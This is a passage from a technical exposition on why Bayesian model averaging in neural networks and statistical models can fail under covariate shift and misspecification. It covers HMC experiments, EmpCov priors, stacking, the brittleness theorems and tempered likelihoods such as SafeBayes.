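| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.054 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.242 | 16% | 1 |
| 3 | 1.763 | 0.377 | 37% | 1 |
| 10 | 4.509 | 0.397 | 46% | 1 |

Since w and −w are equally probable, the average output is the same at d and −d, so its slope at d = 0 is zero. The vanishing-gradient theorem relies on this symmetry. The average still rises as d moves away from zero, because the ReLU cuts off the sums that a negative w pulls below zero, while a positive w can raise them without limit. The slope is only about 0.0001 at d = 0.25, but at d = 3 the average is already 76 per cent too high.

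The drift can produce a confident error. Suppose 1,000 such neurons, each with an independent w, feed an output whose log-odds for the correct class are 13 minus ten times their mean activation. Suppose also that the data determine everything else. At d = 0 the log-odds are 3, so the correct class has a probability of 0.953. At d = 3 the random parts of the activations largely average out, but the drift remains. Almost every sampled network then has log-odds near −4.6, and the average gives the correct class a probability of about 0.012, while the MAP solution still gives it 0.953.

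This example is extreme because all 1,000 neurons push the output in the same direction. If their effects had mixed signs, the drifts would partly cancel, and the random parts would matter more and appear as disagreement between the networks. The mathematics alone therefore does not determine whether a failing average also has high uncertainty.

The general proposition about the average is narrower than its informal summary. Izmailov and colleagues prove it only for large displacements, and they assume that the prior confines the other parameters to a bounded region, which a Gaussian prior does not. Under those assumptions, a sampled network's predicted class no longer depends on the rest of the image once the formerly black pixel is bright enough, unless two classes nearly tie.

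### Accuracy on corrupted images

The problem first appeared in a much larger experiment. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern networks, including the convolutional image classifier ResNet-20. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each sample took an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, according to Wang and Aitchison (2022) in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*. On clean test images, the average beat the MAP solution by more than 5 percentage points. On images pixelated as strongly as the benchmark allows, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for MAP.

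Izmailov and colleagues used much smaller networks to find the cause. The table gives accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST and includes mean-field variational inference, the version that uses independent Gaussians.

| Corruption | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
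| Scaling | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Drawing more samples barely improved the model average, whose accuracy on brightened images was 22.3 per cent with 100 samples and 23.4 per cent with 1,200. With a convolutional network and a heavier-tailed Laplace prior, the average did no better than random guessing on the brightness and fog corruptions, where a deep ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. Several other standard priors failed on the same corruptions. Cold posteriors improved accuracy under noise but made little difference overall.

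The best evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from an experiment that varied only the direction of the noise. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 principal components with the least variance in the training images, MAP's accuracy hardly fell, but the average lost much of its accuracy. When they added noise along the 50 components with the most variance, the two were similarly robust. If the average were weak against noise in general, it would have done worse than MAP in both cases.

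The results on entirely new datasets are more mixed. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the average scored almost 20 points lower than MAP or an ensemble. With fully connected networks, all the methods scored about the same. On STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, the average scored higher than MAP but lower than the ensemble.

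Averaging beat MAP when Izmailov and colleagues altered MNIST so that ten pixels revealed the label during training but not in the test. The convolutional average scored 64.3 per cent, MAP 48.6 per cent and the ensemble 73.0 per cent. These pixels varied a great deal in training, so the data constrained their parameters, unlike those of black pixels. The failure is therefore specific to inputs that leave the region where the training data vary.

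How far the reported uncertainty makes up for the lost accuracy depends on the test. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small network's average was better calibrated than MAP overall, but much worse calibrated than the ensemble when the corruption was strong. For impulse noise and pixelation at the highest intensity, it was also worse calibrated than MAP. The average did well at the easier task of detecting images from a different dataset. Wang and Aitchison used the highest class probability to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The chance that a random house number received lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image was 0.874 with HMC and 0.788 with an ensemble, where guessing would give 0.5.

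### Why cheaper methods largely escape

Several approximations to the Bayesian average do well under covariate shift, even though the most accurate one does badly. Most of them do well because they stay close to MAP training. A deep ensemble averages several near-MAP solutions, each with small parameters along the undetermined directions. Monte Carlo dropout removes random units from one such solution, which cannot make the network depend on the border pixels if it did not before. SWAG fits a Gaussian to parameter settings collected at the end of training, after regularisation has shrunk the undetermined parameters.

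Mean-field variational inference partly avoids this failure because its approximation is crude. With the two equal pixels, the true posterior is narrow for w₁ + w₂ and wide for w₁ − w₂. Independent Gaussians for w₁ and w₂ cannot represent this correlation, and the closest fit is narrow in both directions. But with a single always-black pixel, the undetermined direction is just one parameter, so the method reproduces the prior. A Gaussian family that allowed correlations would show the full failure. The accuracies under Gaussian noise are consistent with this explanation, since mean-field inference falls between MAP and HMC.

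MAP's robustness comes from both regularisation and small starting values. The likelihood gives no gradient for a parameter attached to a dead pixel, so without a penalty the parameter keeps its starting value, which is usually small. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without a penalty remained competitive, but when they raised the range of the starting values from 0.001 to 1, accuracy fell on most corruptions. An ensemble whose members started from large random values would presumably share some of the Bayesian model average's weakness.

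Models that are linear in their parameters avoid this failure for a different reason. If an input moves off the training data by a vector v, the prediction changes by wᵀv, and the component of w along v still follows the prior. With a prior centred on zero, this change has mean zero and variance vᵀΣ₀v, where Σ₀ is the prior covariance, so the averaged prediction stays equal to the MAP prediction and only the uncertainty grows. Supporters of averaging want this behaviour, but the one-neuron example loses it because the random term passes through a ReLU.

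In these experiments, ensembles and dropout did well on shifted data because they departed from the exact posterior. Good results from these methods on shifted data are therefore weak evidence for Bayesian averaging itself.

### A prior shaped by the inputs

If the posterior will equal the prior along some directions, the modeller can choose a prior that is harmless there. Izmailov and colleagues proposed the empirical covariance prior, or EmpCov, for the first layer:

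p(w) = N(0, κΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of the image patches for convolutional networks, κ sets the overall scale, and ε is a small constant. Along a principal component in which the inputs have variance s², the prior variance is κs² + ε. For a pixel that is always black, it is ε. In the one-neuron example, reducing the prior variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers the average output at d = 3 from 1.763 to 1.000.

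EmpCov made the average competitive with deep ensembles for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains under noise and on new datasets. The gains were narrower for convolutional networks on MNIST. Accuracy rose from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent under Gaussian noise and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent under impulse noise, but it hardly improved under the brightness and fog corruptions and fell slightly under stripes.

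Brightness and fog expose a different weakness by raising the average intensity of an image. If every pixel rises by c, the output of a filter rises by c times the sum of its parameters. When that sum is negative, a large enough c pushes every output below zero, and the ReLU sets them all to zero, erasing the feature. Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's parameters small. This greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog, but not under Gaussian noise. The need for a separate prior for a separate corruption suggests that this approach will work poorly when the corruptions cannot be listed in advance.

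EmpCov also assumes that directions with little variation carry little information, which is reasonable for photographs but can be wrong for other data. Wang and Aitchison point out that Zellner's g-prior, proposed in 1986, instead uses the inverse of the covariance, which gives low-variance inputs larger parameters. They suspect that it suits data whose informative features have very different scales. On the altered MNIST images with ten clue pixels, EmpCov did not help either kind of network, because the misleading pixels varied strongly and so received a wide prior. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the average with EmpCov still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast.

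Wang and Aitchison showed that EmpCov is equivalent to keeping the ordinary prior and multiplying the inputs by the square root of their training covariance, which shrinks the directions that hardly varied. They then developed ShiftMatch, a correction that needs no new training. It transforms each layer's activations on a batch of corrupted images until their means and spatial covariances match those of the training data. Accuracy under the strongest corruption rose by 24.6 points for HMC and 12.4 points for ensembles, which left the two about equal. That gives some support to the diagnosis, since correcting the statistics removed HMC's disadvantage. But ShiftMatch needs a batch of many test images that share the same corruption, and an attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each image would not provide one.

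### Doubts about the sampler and newer priors

Wang and Aitchison also confirmed that the uncorrected HMC average did worse than ensembles at every level of corruption. But they reused the samples from the 2021 experiment, so they checked the evaluation and not the sampling.

Lucius Bushnaq questioned the sampling in a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. HMC users compare independent runs, called chains, by dividing the variance of the pooled chains by the average variance within a chain. A ratio near one suggests the chains have explored the same region. For the networks' predictions on CIFAR-10, about 91 per cent of the ratios were below 1.1, but for some of the parameters they were very large. Bushnaq argues that the posterior is a distribution over parameters, so agreement between predictions is not enough to show that the chains sampled it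 well. He suspects that the chains spend too much time in small regions of good fit, whose solutions generalise badly, and too little in large ones.

The objection is worth taking seriously for the ResNet-20, where nobody can check the samples against an exact answer, and a better sampler might change the figure of 44 per cent. But Bushnaq describes the HMC average as generalising worse than ordinary training, when it generalised better on clean test images. His premise that nothing can beat Bayesian updating also requires a correct prior. The result for dead pixels follows from Bayes' rule and does not depend on the sampler, so even perfect sampling would draw those parameters from the prior.

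A parameter can follow its prior without harming predictions. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear network with one input and M hidden units, f(x) = ∑ₘ uₘvₘx. The data can determine only the sum β = ∑ₘ uₘvₘ. If every parameter has the prior N(0, τ²), then given β, each has a posterior mean of zero and a variance that approaches τ² as M grows, and the covariance of uₘ and vₘ is β/M. With many hidden units, each parameter looks like a draw from the prior, but every network with the correct β still computes βx for every x, including values far from the training data.

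Kobialka and colleagues call this "prior conformity" and extend the analysis to ReLU networks. It arises because many combinations of parameters compute the same function. With always-black pixels, however, the combinations that fit the data give different outputs once those pixels are no longer black. Comparing the posterior of single parameters with the prior therefore cannot show whether a network is fragile. That requires checking its predictions on inputs away from the data. Kobialka and colleagues also recommend the Gaussian prior with equal variances, which respects several of the network's symmetries. The propositions of Izmailov and colleagues show that this prior leaves the average vulnerable.

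Other researchers have changed what the distribution covers or how it arises. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, multiply the output of each hidden unit by a random variable instead of giving every connection its own distribution. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) drops the explicit prior and learns a distribution over networks that all fit the training data perfectly, relying on the optimiser's tendencies to weight them. The paper claims robust results on shifted data. But the training data provide no gradient for a parameter attached to a dead pixel, so its distribution should stay where it started. The results may therefore depend heavily on the starting distribution, as in the experiments with large starting values.

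*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the prior depend on both the training inputs and the new input x. The posterior weights can then change for an unusual input, whereas standard averaging fixes them before x is known. Since inputs from the shifted distribution are usually unavailable during training, the method simulates shifts by drawing different subsets of the training data. These subsets can represent a change in the mix of familiar inputs, but the same border pixels are black in every subset of MNIST, so the simulated shifts never include an image with those pixels lit.

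## Failure where the posterior settles on a wrong model

Averaging fails on always-black pixels because the training data contain no information about some parameters. The opposite failure occurs when the data distinguish sharply between models but all of them are wrong. The posterior then puts nearly all its weight on the model closest to the truth, even if a mixture of models would predict better. This violates the first of the four conditions for a correct belief, that some model under consideration produces the answers. The same network can have both failures, in different directions of its parameter space.

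### How a small advantage becomes near certainty

Log-likelihoods add up over observations, so small differences in fit accumulate. If two models have equal prior weight and one's log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.01 nats per observation, the difference after 1,000 observations is 10 nats, which gives posterior odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in that model's favor. The odds depend only on this difference, so they can be just as high when both models are bad.

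Suppose a coin lands heads 505 times in 1,000 tosses. Model A assigns heads log-odds of 1 (a probability of 0.731), and model B assigns log-odds of −1 (0.269). The prior weights the two models equally. Each head multiplies the odds for A by e and each tail divides them by e, so the ten extra heads leave the odds for A at e¹⁰. The table shows the model average as tosses arrive in this proportion.

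| Tosses | Heads | Odds for A | Averaged probability of heads | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| 200 | 101 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.676 | 0.048 |
| 600 | 303 | 403 to 1 | 0.730 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 505 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.731 | 0.00002 |

The average is almost correct at first and gets worse with more data. By the end, the disagreement is almost zero, although the observed frequency of 0.505 is far from both models. Mutual information doesn't account for the possibility that none of the listed models is right, so a system that rejects inputs with high disagreement would accept this prediction.

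With a fair coin, neither model is closer to the truth, but the posterior usually concentrates on one of them. The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails after 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 32. In about 87 per cent of such experiments, one model ends up ahead by more than 400 to 1 by chance.

A near tie like this also makes the posterior easy to manipulate. If an attacker adds 20 invented tails, less than 2 per cent of the enlarged record, the odds change from e¹⁰ for A to e¹⁰ for B, and the averaged probability of heads falls from 0.731 to 0.269. A clear lead is much harder to overturn. If 750 of the original tosses had been heads, the attacker would need 500 invented tails just to make the odds even.

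The "closest" model is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is the average log-probability lost by predicting with the model instead of the truth. The closest model can still be badly wrong about rare events. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of fitting a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The posterior settles on the correct mean and standard deviation, but the probability of a six-standard-deviation event can be wrong by a factor of 14 million. They admit that this case is extreme, since even modest amounts of data would reveal it, but moderately fat tails are harder to detect. Because the divergence averages over data like the training data, errors on rare inputs hardly affect which model the posterior settles on, yet an evasion attacker can choose those inputs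 deliberately.

### Selecting a model or combining several

Pedro Domingos found this collapse in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction* (1997), which applied model averaging to classifiers made of if–then rules. In two of its four applications, averaging was less accurate than simpler methods, and in the other two it usually gave the same result as the single best rule. The weights were very uneven even when the models' accuracies hardly differed, and often only one model had any influence.

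In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (2000), Domingos compared Bayesian averaging of rule sets with two cruder methods, partitioning and bagging. Bagging trains each model on a random resample of the data and gives each an equal vote. Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates. He traced this to a marked tendency to overfit, which contradicted the belief that Bayesian averaging avoids overfitting.

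Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the results were unsurprising and that the method was not at fault. In his view, model averaging is "soft model selection", because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data. The difference from combining models shows in the two likelihoods:

averaging: ∑ₕ p(h) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)

combination: ∏ᵢ ∑ₕ vₕ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)

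In the first expression, a single hypothesis h has to account for every observation, while in the second, different observations can come from different hypotheses, in proportions given by the combination weights vₕ.

Minka's example has three overlapping circles in a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each of three classifiers uses only one circle. An equal vote among the classifiers labels every point correctly. Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to whichever classifier fits best, so its accuracy on test data falls as the training set grows. Minka notes that the weight would eventually shift this way even if the error rates were 20 and 19.99 per cent. If the likelihood treats errors as random label noise at a rate of 20 per cent, the better classifier gains an average of 0.00014 nats per observation, and the expected odds in its favour reach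 e¹⁰ after about 72,000 observations.

If Minka is right, applying Bayes' rule to combinations of models should remove the deficit that Domingos found. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 50 data sets in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. They trained ten decision trees on resamples of each data set and combined them in several ways. Their Bayesian combination averaged over 59,049 weightings of the ten trees. They also calculated that ordinary posterior weighting gives a tree that classifies 95 of 100 examples correctly 17 times the weight of one that classifies 94 correctly. At the same accuracies on 1,000 examples, the ratio would exceed two trillion.

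| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| Single tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bayesian combination | 83.93% |

Averaging did worse than a single tree, perhaps because it mostly selected one of the trees trained on a resample. The results support Minka's argument, because the ten trees stayed the same and only the hypotheses to which Bayes' rule was applied changed. But the evidence is weaker than it appears from the means. Two of the 50 data sets account for about 70 per cent of the gap between averaging and bagging, and the advantage of this combination over bagging and boosting was not statistically significant.

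Combination also limits the attacker's gain in the coin example. The mixture of A and B that best fits the 1,000 genuine tosses gives A a weight of 0.511 and predicts heads with probability 0.505. Adding the 20 invented tails lowers A's weight to 0.489 and the predicted probability to 0.495. The false records change the prediction roughly in proportion to their number, whereas under averaging they reverse it.

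### The average loss and the loss of the average

Jensen's inequality gives a more general account of why the posterior collapses. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For any distribution q over the parameters, therefore,

−log E_q[p(y | x, w)] ≤ −E_q[log p(y | x, w)]

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, which is what matters to someone using the system. The right side is the average of the models' separate losses. The two sides are equal only if all the models with positive weight give the observed answer the same probability. With equal weights on A and B, the average loss on the 1,000 tosses is 0.813 nats per toss, but the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.693, a gap of 0.120.

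The Bayesian posterior targets the right side. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, starts from the known result that the posterior is the distribution q that minimises

−(1/n) ∑ᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)/n

The first term is the average loss on the training data. It is linear in q, so spreading weight over several models cannot bring it below the best model's loss. Only the second term, a penalty for moving away from the prior, keeps the weight spread out, and its influence shrinks as n grows. In the coin example, moving all the weight to A lowers the average loss from 0.813 to 0.808 but raises the averaged prediction's loss from 0.693 to 0.808.

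Masegosa's lemma shows that, with unlimited data, collapsing onto the best model is optimal for prediction exactly when no mixture would predict better. This can happen even if all the models are wrong. If the coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time, for example, A alone would beat every mixture of A and B. His conclusion that Bayesian methods are suboptimal for prediction unless the models are perfectly specified is therefore broader than his lemma supports.

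To favour mixtures where they help, Masegosa derives a tighter bound on the averaged prediction's loss by subtracting a measure of diversity from the average loss:

V(q) = E[ Var_q(p(y | x, w)) / (2 max_w p(y | x, w)²) ]

The variance is large when the models give different probabilities to the observed answer. For A and B, V recovers 0.050 of the 0.120 gap, and a refined version recovers 0.082. Minimising the new bound favours models that fit reasonably well and differ from one another. Masegosa tested the bound with small networks on two image datasets. All members of an ensemble started from identical parameters, so only the diversity term could separate them. The resulting ensembles predicted better than single models. The variational versions also improved on ordinary variational inference, except in classifying CIFAR-10 images, where none of them beat the MAP solution.

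Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, approach the left side of the inequality directly. Their method draws m parameter settings from q and minimises

−(1/n) ∑ᵢ E[ log( (1/m) ∑ⱼ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wⱼ) ) ] + KL(q ‖ prior)/(βn)

With m = 1 and β = 1, the objective is the usual one for variational inference. As m grows, its first term approaches the loss of the averaged prediction. In one test, the data came from two well-separated clusters, and the model was a single normal distribution with fixed width and unknown mean. After five observations, the Bayesian prediction had a divergence of 9.6 bits from the true distribution, compared with 0.38 bits for the new method in the limit of large m. With infinite data, the Bayesian divergence would rise to 10.0 bits, while the new method's would fall to zero.

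Morningstar and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 points from each of three regression problems with deliberately misspecified noise. Their method reduced the divergence from 46.2, 20.3 and 14.2 under ordinary variational inference to 0.2, 0.03 and 0.15. These problems suited the method because a mixture of models could represent the data much better than any single model. They expect less misspecification in image classification, where they still report some improvement. They say that fitting an explicit mixture also works, but that mixtures are hard to fit in general.

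When diversity is rewarded, disagreement between A and B represents the randomness of the coin, though it would ordinarily count as epistemic uncertainty that more data could resolve. If heads keep coming up at the same rate, the best mixture of A and B keeps its nearly equal weights, and the disagreement stays at about 0.111 however many tosses arrive. The reward also applies only to training observations, so neither method rewards disagreement about an image that an evasion attacker has pushed away from the training data.

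### Stacking

Stacking is a way of combining models that have already been fitted. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose nonnegative combination weights v₁, …, v_K that add up to one and maximise

(1/n) ∑ᵢ log ∑ₖ vₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

Here y₋ᵢ is all the observations except the i-th. Each model predicts each observation from the others, so memorising the data can't increase its weight. As n grows, the weights approach those of the best possible mixture of the candidates, whereas the posterior weights concentrate on one candidate.

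Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, written N(3.4, 1), and eight candidates, N(1, 1) to N(8, 1). The posterior converges on N(3, 1), which has a divergence of 0.08 nats from the truth. The best mixture gives N(3, 1) a weight of about 0.6 and N(4, 1) about 0.4, which reduces the divergence to about 0.01. The divergence can't reach zero because mixing candidates with different means gives a variance above 1.

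Posterior weights also depend on how often a model appears in the list of candidates. When Yao and colleagues added copies of N(4, 1), its total posterior weight rose and the averaged predictions got worse, but stacking was unaffected. Someone who can submit candidate models could exploit this without changing the data. Stacking is less reliable in small samples, where its estimates of predictive accuracy are noisy. Yao and colleagues found these estimates poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

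The two methods also respond differently to a false record in the normal example. After 1,000 observations with a mean of 3.4, N(3, 1) leads N(4, 1) by 100 nats. An observation y shifts the log-odds towards N(4, 1) by y − 3.5, so a single false value of 114 puts N(4, 1) ahead by about 36,000 to 1. Anyone checking the data would notice 114, but 45 false values of 6, each only 2.6 standard deviations from the true mean, have a similar effect. Under stacking, the value of 114 gives N(8, 1) only about a thousandth of the total weight.

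That protection covers only the combination weights. False records can still distort the candidate models themselves if the models have parameters to estimate. Stacking also bases each model's weight on its performance on ordinary data and keeps that weight fixed across inputs. An evasion attacker can therefore still look for inputs where the heavily weighted models make the same mistake.

### Bayesian brittleness

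Owhadi and colleagues showed that whether a slightly wrong model is safe from these failures depends on what "slightly" means. They proved in their brittleness theorems that two people can use almost identical models, observe the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

A longer paper by the same researchers, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), gives an example of estimating the mean of a distribution on [0, 1] from a single observation, 0.5. Model a has one parameter θ, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and larger values of θ move probability towards 1. By symmetry, its posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model b is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 it multiplies the density in a narrow gap around 0.5 by 10⁻⁹.

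The values of θ above 0.999 start with only a thousandth of the prior probability and fit the observation badly, but they have no gap. After the observation, the odds in their favour are therefore about 1,200 to 1, and the estimated mean is close to 1. A third model with its gap arranged the other way gives an estimate close to 0. Narrowing the gap brings the models arbitrarily close in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The estimates still stay far apart as long as the observation is precise enough to fall entirely within the gap, because Bayes' rule uses the density at the observed value and total variation does not constrain the density at a single point.

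Priors that agree on a large but finite amount of information can still give very different posterior estimates. Suppose the modeller specifies a joint distribution for the first k moments of the unknown distribution, such as its mean and mean square, and leaves the rest of the prior open. As measurements become more precise, the lowest and highest posterior estimates of the mean consistent with this information approach 0 and 1. This holds for any k and any number of observations.

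These theorems assume continuous data, fine measurements and freedom to choose the worst prior from an infinite-dimensional set. Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, or when a finite number of parameters describes everything unknown about the prior. A classifier has finitely many labels but continuous inputs, so the theorems do not directly show how brittle its posterior is.

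One objection is that the worst priors are tailored to the data. A modeller who chose the prior first would need an extraordinary coincidence to put a gap exactly where the observation falls. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors always depend on the data in Bayesian sensitivity analysis, so accepting this objection would mean dismissing the whole field. They add that calling the dependence excessive is circular if the only sign of excess is that the result is brittle. Another objection is that such priors make the observed data absurdly improbable. Owhadi and colleagues answer that these priors are not isolated pathologies, and that there are more of them as the number of observations grows.

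The replies argue that it is legitimate to ask about the worst case, but they don't show that priors chosen in practice are likely to behave this way. The third reply does identify a real tension between robustness and learning. If all the models gave the data the same probability, the posterior would equal the prior, so inference would be perfectly robust but nothing would be learned. Learning requires likelihoods that differ, and small differences compound. Changing a model's density by 1 per cent at each of 1,000 observations can change its odds by a factor of about 21,000.

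The objection about tailored priors is weaker when an adversary supplies the data, because a white-box attacker chooses the observations after the modeller has committed to a prior. The attacker can look for values to which nearly all the plausible models give a tiny density, and submit those that favour the desired conclusion. The theorems do not show that an ordinary model has such values, but if they exist, they no longer have to appear in the data by chance.

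## Tempered and reweighted likelihoods as a repair

Likelihoods multiply, so small errors in a model compound until the posterior puts almost all its probability on a wrong answer. Several statisticians have proposed slowing this down by lowering the likelihood weight, the exponent on an observation's likelihood, below one for some or all observations. Deep-learning researchers found that their networks often predicted better with weights above one, which count the data more than once.

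### Changing every weight or only one

Suppose w is an unknown mean with prior N(0, 1), and ten observations yᵢ have noise with variance one. If observation i has likelihood weight bᵢ, the posterior is normal with

variance = 1 / (1 + ∑ᵢ bᵢ) and mean = ∑ᵢ bᵢyᵢ / (1 + ∑ᵢ bᵢ)

With every weight at one, the variance is 1/11, or 0.091. A tempered likelihood gives all observations a common weight other than one. With a weight of 0.1, the ten observations count as one and the variance is 0.5, while a weight of 10 makes them count as a hundred and reduces the variance to 0.0099. A cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. For a normal posterior, this multiplies the variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged.

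Now let nine of the observations be 0 and the tenth 100. The last column of the table adds a second parameter, also with prior N(0, 1), that does not affect any of the observations.

| Change | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Variance of the undetermined parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.09 | 0.091 | 1 |
| All weights 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All weights 10 | 9.90 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.0091 | 0.1 |
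| Weight 0.01 on the outlier only | 0.10 | 0.100 | 1 |

Only the last change removes the outlier's influence. Tempering at 0.1 lowers the mean from 9.09 to 5 only because it moves the mean towards the centre of the prior. If the prior had been centred on 50, the same tempering would have moved the mean from 13.6 to 30, further from the nine observations at 0. The cold posterior makes things worse in one respect, because it keeps the mean at 9.09 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.095. Nine of the ten observations now lie 95 standard deviations from the estimate.

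### Regression on points that fit too well

The strongest case for a common weight below one comes from Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They used ordinary linear regression and averaged over models with 0 to 50 input variables, or 0 to 100 in a second version. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On tails, they drew the inputs at random and set y to 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set all the inputs and y to zero.

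The points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression line, but they violate the models' assumption that the noise has the same variance everywhere. They make up half the data and have no noise, while the other points have a noise variance of 1/20. The best single model uses four variables and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the two. It contains the correct regression line and correctly predicts the size of its own squared error. According to the usual belief about misspecified models, the posterior should concentrate on it.

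Instead, the posterior moved to models with far too many variables. Its predictions were overconfident and had a large squared error. It eventually recovered, but this took far more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it would never recover. When they removed the points at zero and made the noise variance uniform, standard averaging did very well, and extra variables did not make it worse.

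In this failure, unlike the collapse onto one wrong model, the average over large models fits the data better than any single model does. At an input of zero, all the models predict nearly the same value, so the averaged prediction is narrow. Away from zero they disagree, which widens it. The average can therefore resemble noise that vanishes at one point, although no model in the list has such noise. This lowers the logarithmic loss, so Bayes' rule gives the large models more weight. But the resulting fit has large, spurious coefficients and predicts y itself badly.

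Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, called SafeBayes, is a tempered likelihood whose common weight η comes from the data. The algorithm has three steps:

1. List candidate values of η. In the experiments these were 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the posterior from the earlier observations with weight η, and then record the average of the models' separate losses on the new observation.
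3. Add up the losses and choose the η with the smallest total.

The second step uses the average of the losses rather than the loss of the averaged prediction, which stayed low while the regression went wrong. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by the loss of the averaged prediction, as a Bayesian would, η stayed close to one and did not help. The average of the losses is high whenever the models with high posterior weight disagree about the next observation, so it penalises the imitation.

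Masegosa, and Morningstar and colleagues, recommended the reverse for misspecified models, which was to optimise the loss of the averaged prediction. The two recommendations serve different purposes. Someone who needs good probabilities should reward useful disagreement between the models. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for the logarithmic loss, and that SafeBayes is for people who want accurate point predictions and a reliable estimate of the error in those predictions.

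SafeBayes did well in the experiments. With 100 data points and polynomial inputs, it chose η ≈ 0.4. In the main experiments it needed about twice as much data as it did under a correct model, which is the best one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model it was only slightly worse than standard averaging. The theory is weaker, because the existing convergence proof requires a bound on how much the densities of any two models can differ, which regression with normal noise does not satisfy, and because the proof applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes, not to the final posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often such failures occur in practice.

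An adversary could choose the inputs, though. The damaging points in this experiment fit the best model perfectly, so anyone looking for outliers would leave them in. However, an attacker would need to contribute about half of the data to reproduce the experiment exactly.

### Data that only resemble the model's

Another argument for tempering changes the event on which Bayes' rule conditions. Ordinarily, that event is that the model produced exactly the observed records. Miller and Dunson's *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) conditions on the weaker event that the model produced some idealised data set within a distance ε of the observed one, which allows the records to contain a limited amount of corruption. The resulting "coarsened" posterior has the same mathematical form as the posterior in approximate Bayesian computation, a method that accepts parameter settings whose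 simulated data are close enough to the real data.

Computing this posterior directly is hard. But if the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ε has an exponential prior with rate α, an ordinary posterior with a tempered likelihood approximates it. For n observations the common weight is

ζ = α / (α + n)

The n observations then count as only nζ observations, which never exceeds α however large n is. So α is roughly the number of observations after which the modeller stops trusting the model's finer distinctions.

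For the coin with 505 heads in 1,000 tosses, with α = 100, the odds for model A are 2.5 to 1 instead of 22,026 to 1, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.598. The twenty invented tails then lower it to 0.403. The attacker can still shift the prediction, but by about 0.20 instead of 0.46, and the posterior no longer puts nearly all its weight on one model.

However, a common weight cannot change which of two models with equal prior probability is ahead. In the normal example with 1,000 observations and a single false value of 114, setting α = 100 reduces the odds for N(4, 1) over N(3, 1) to 2.6 to 1, but the false value still outweighs all the genuine ones, as it would under any common weight.

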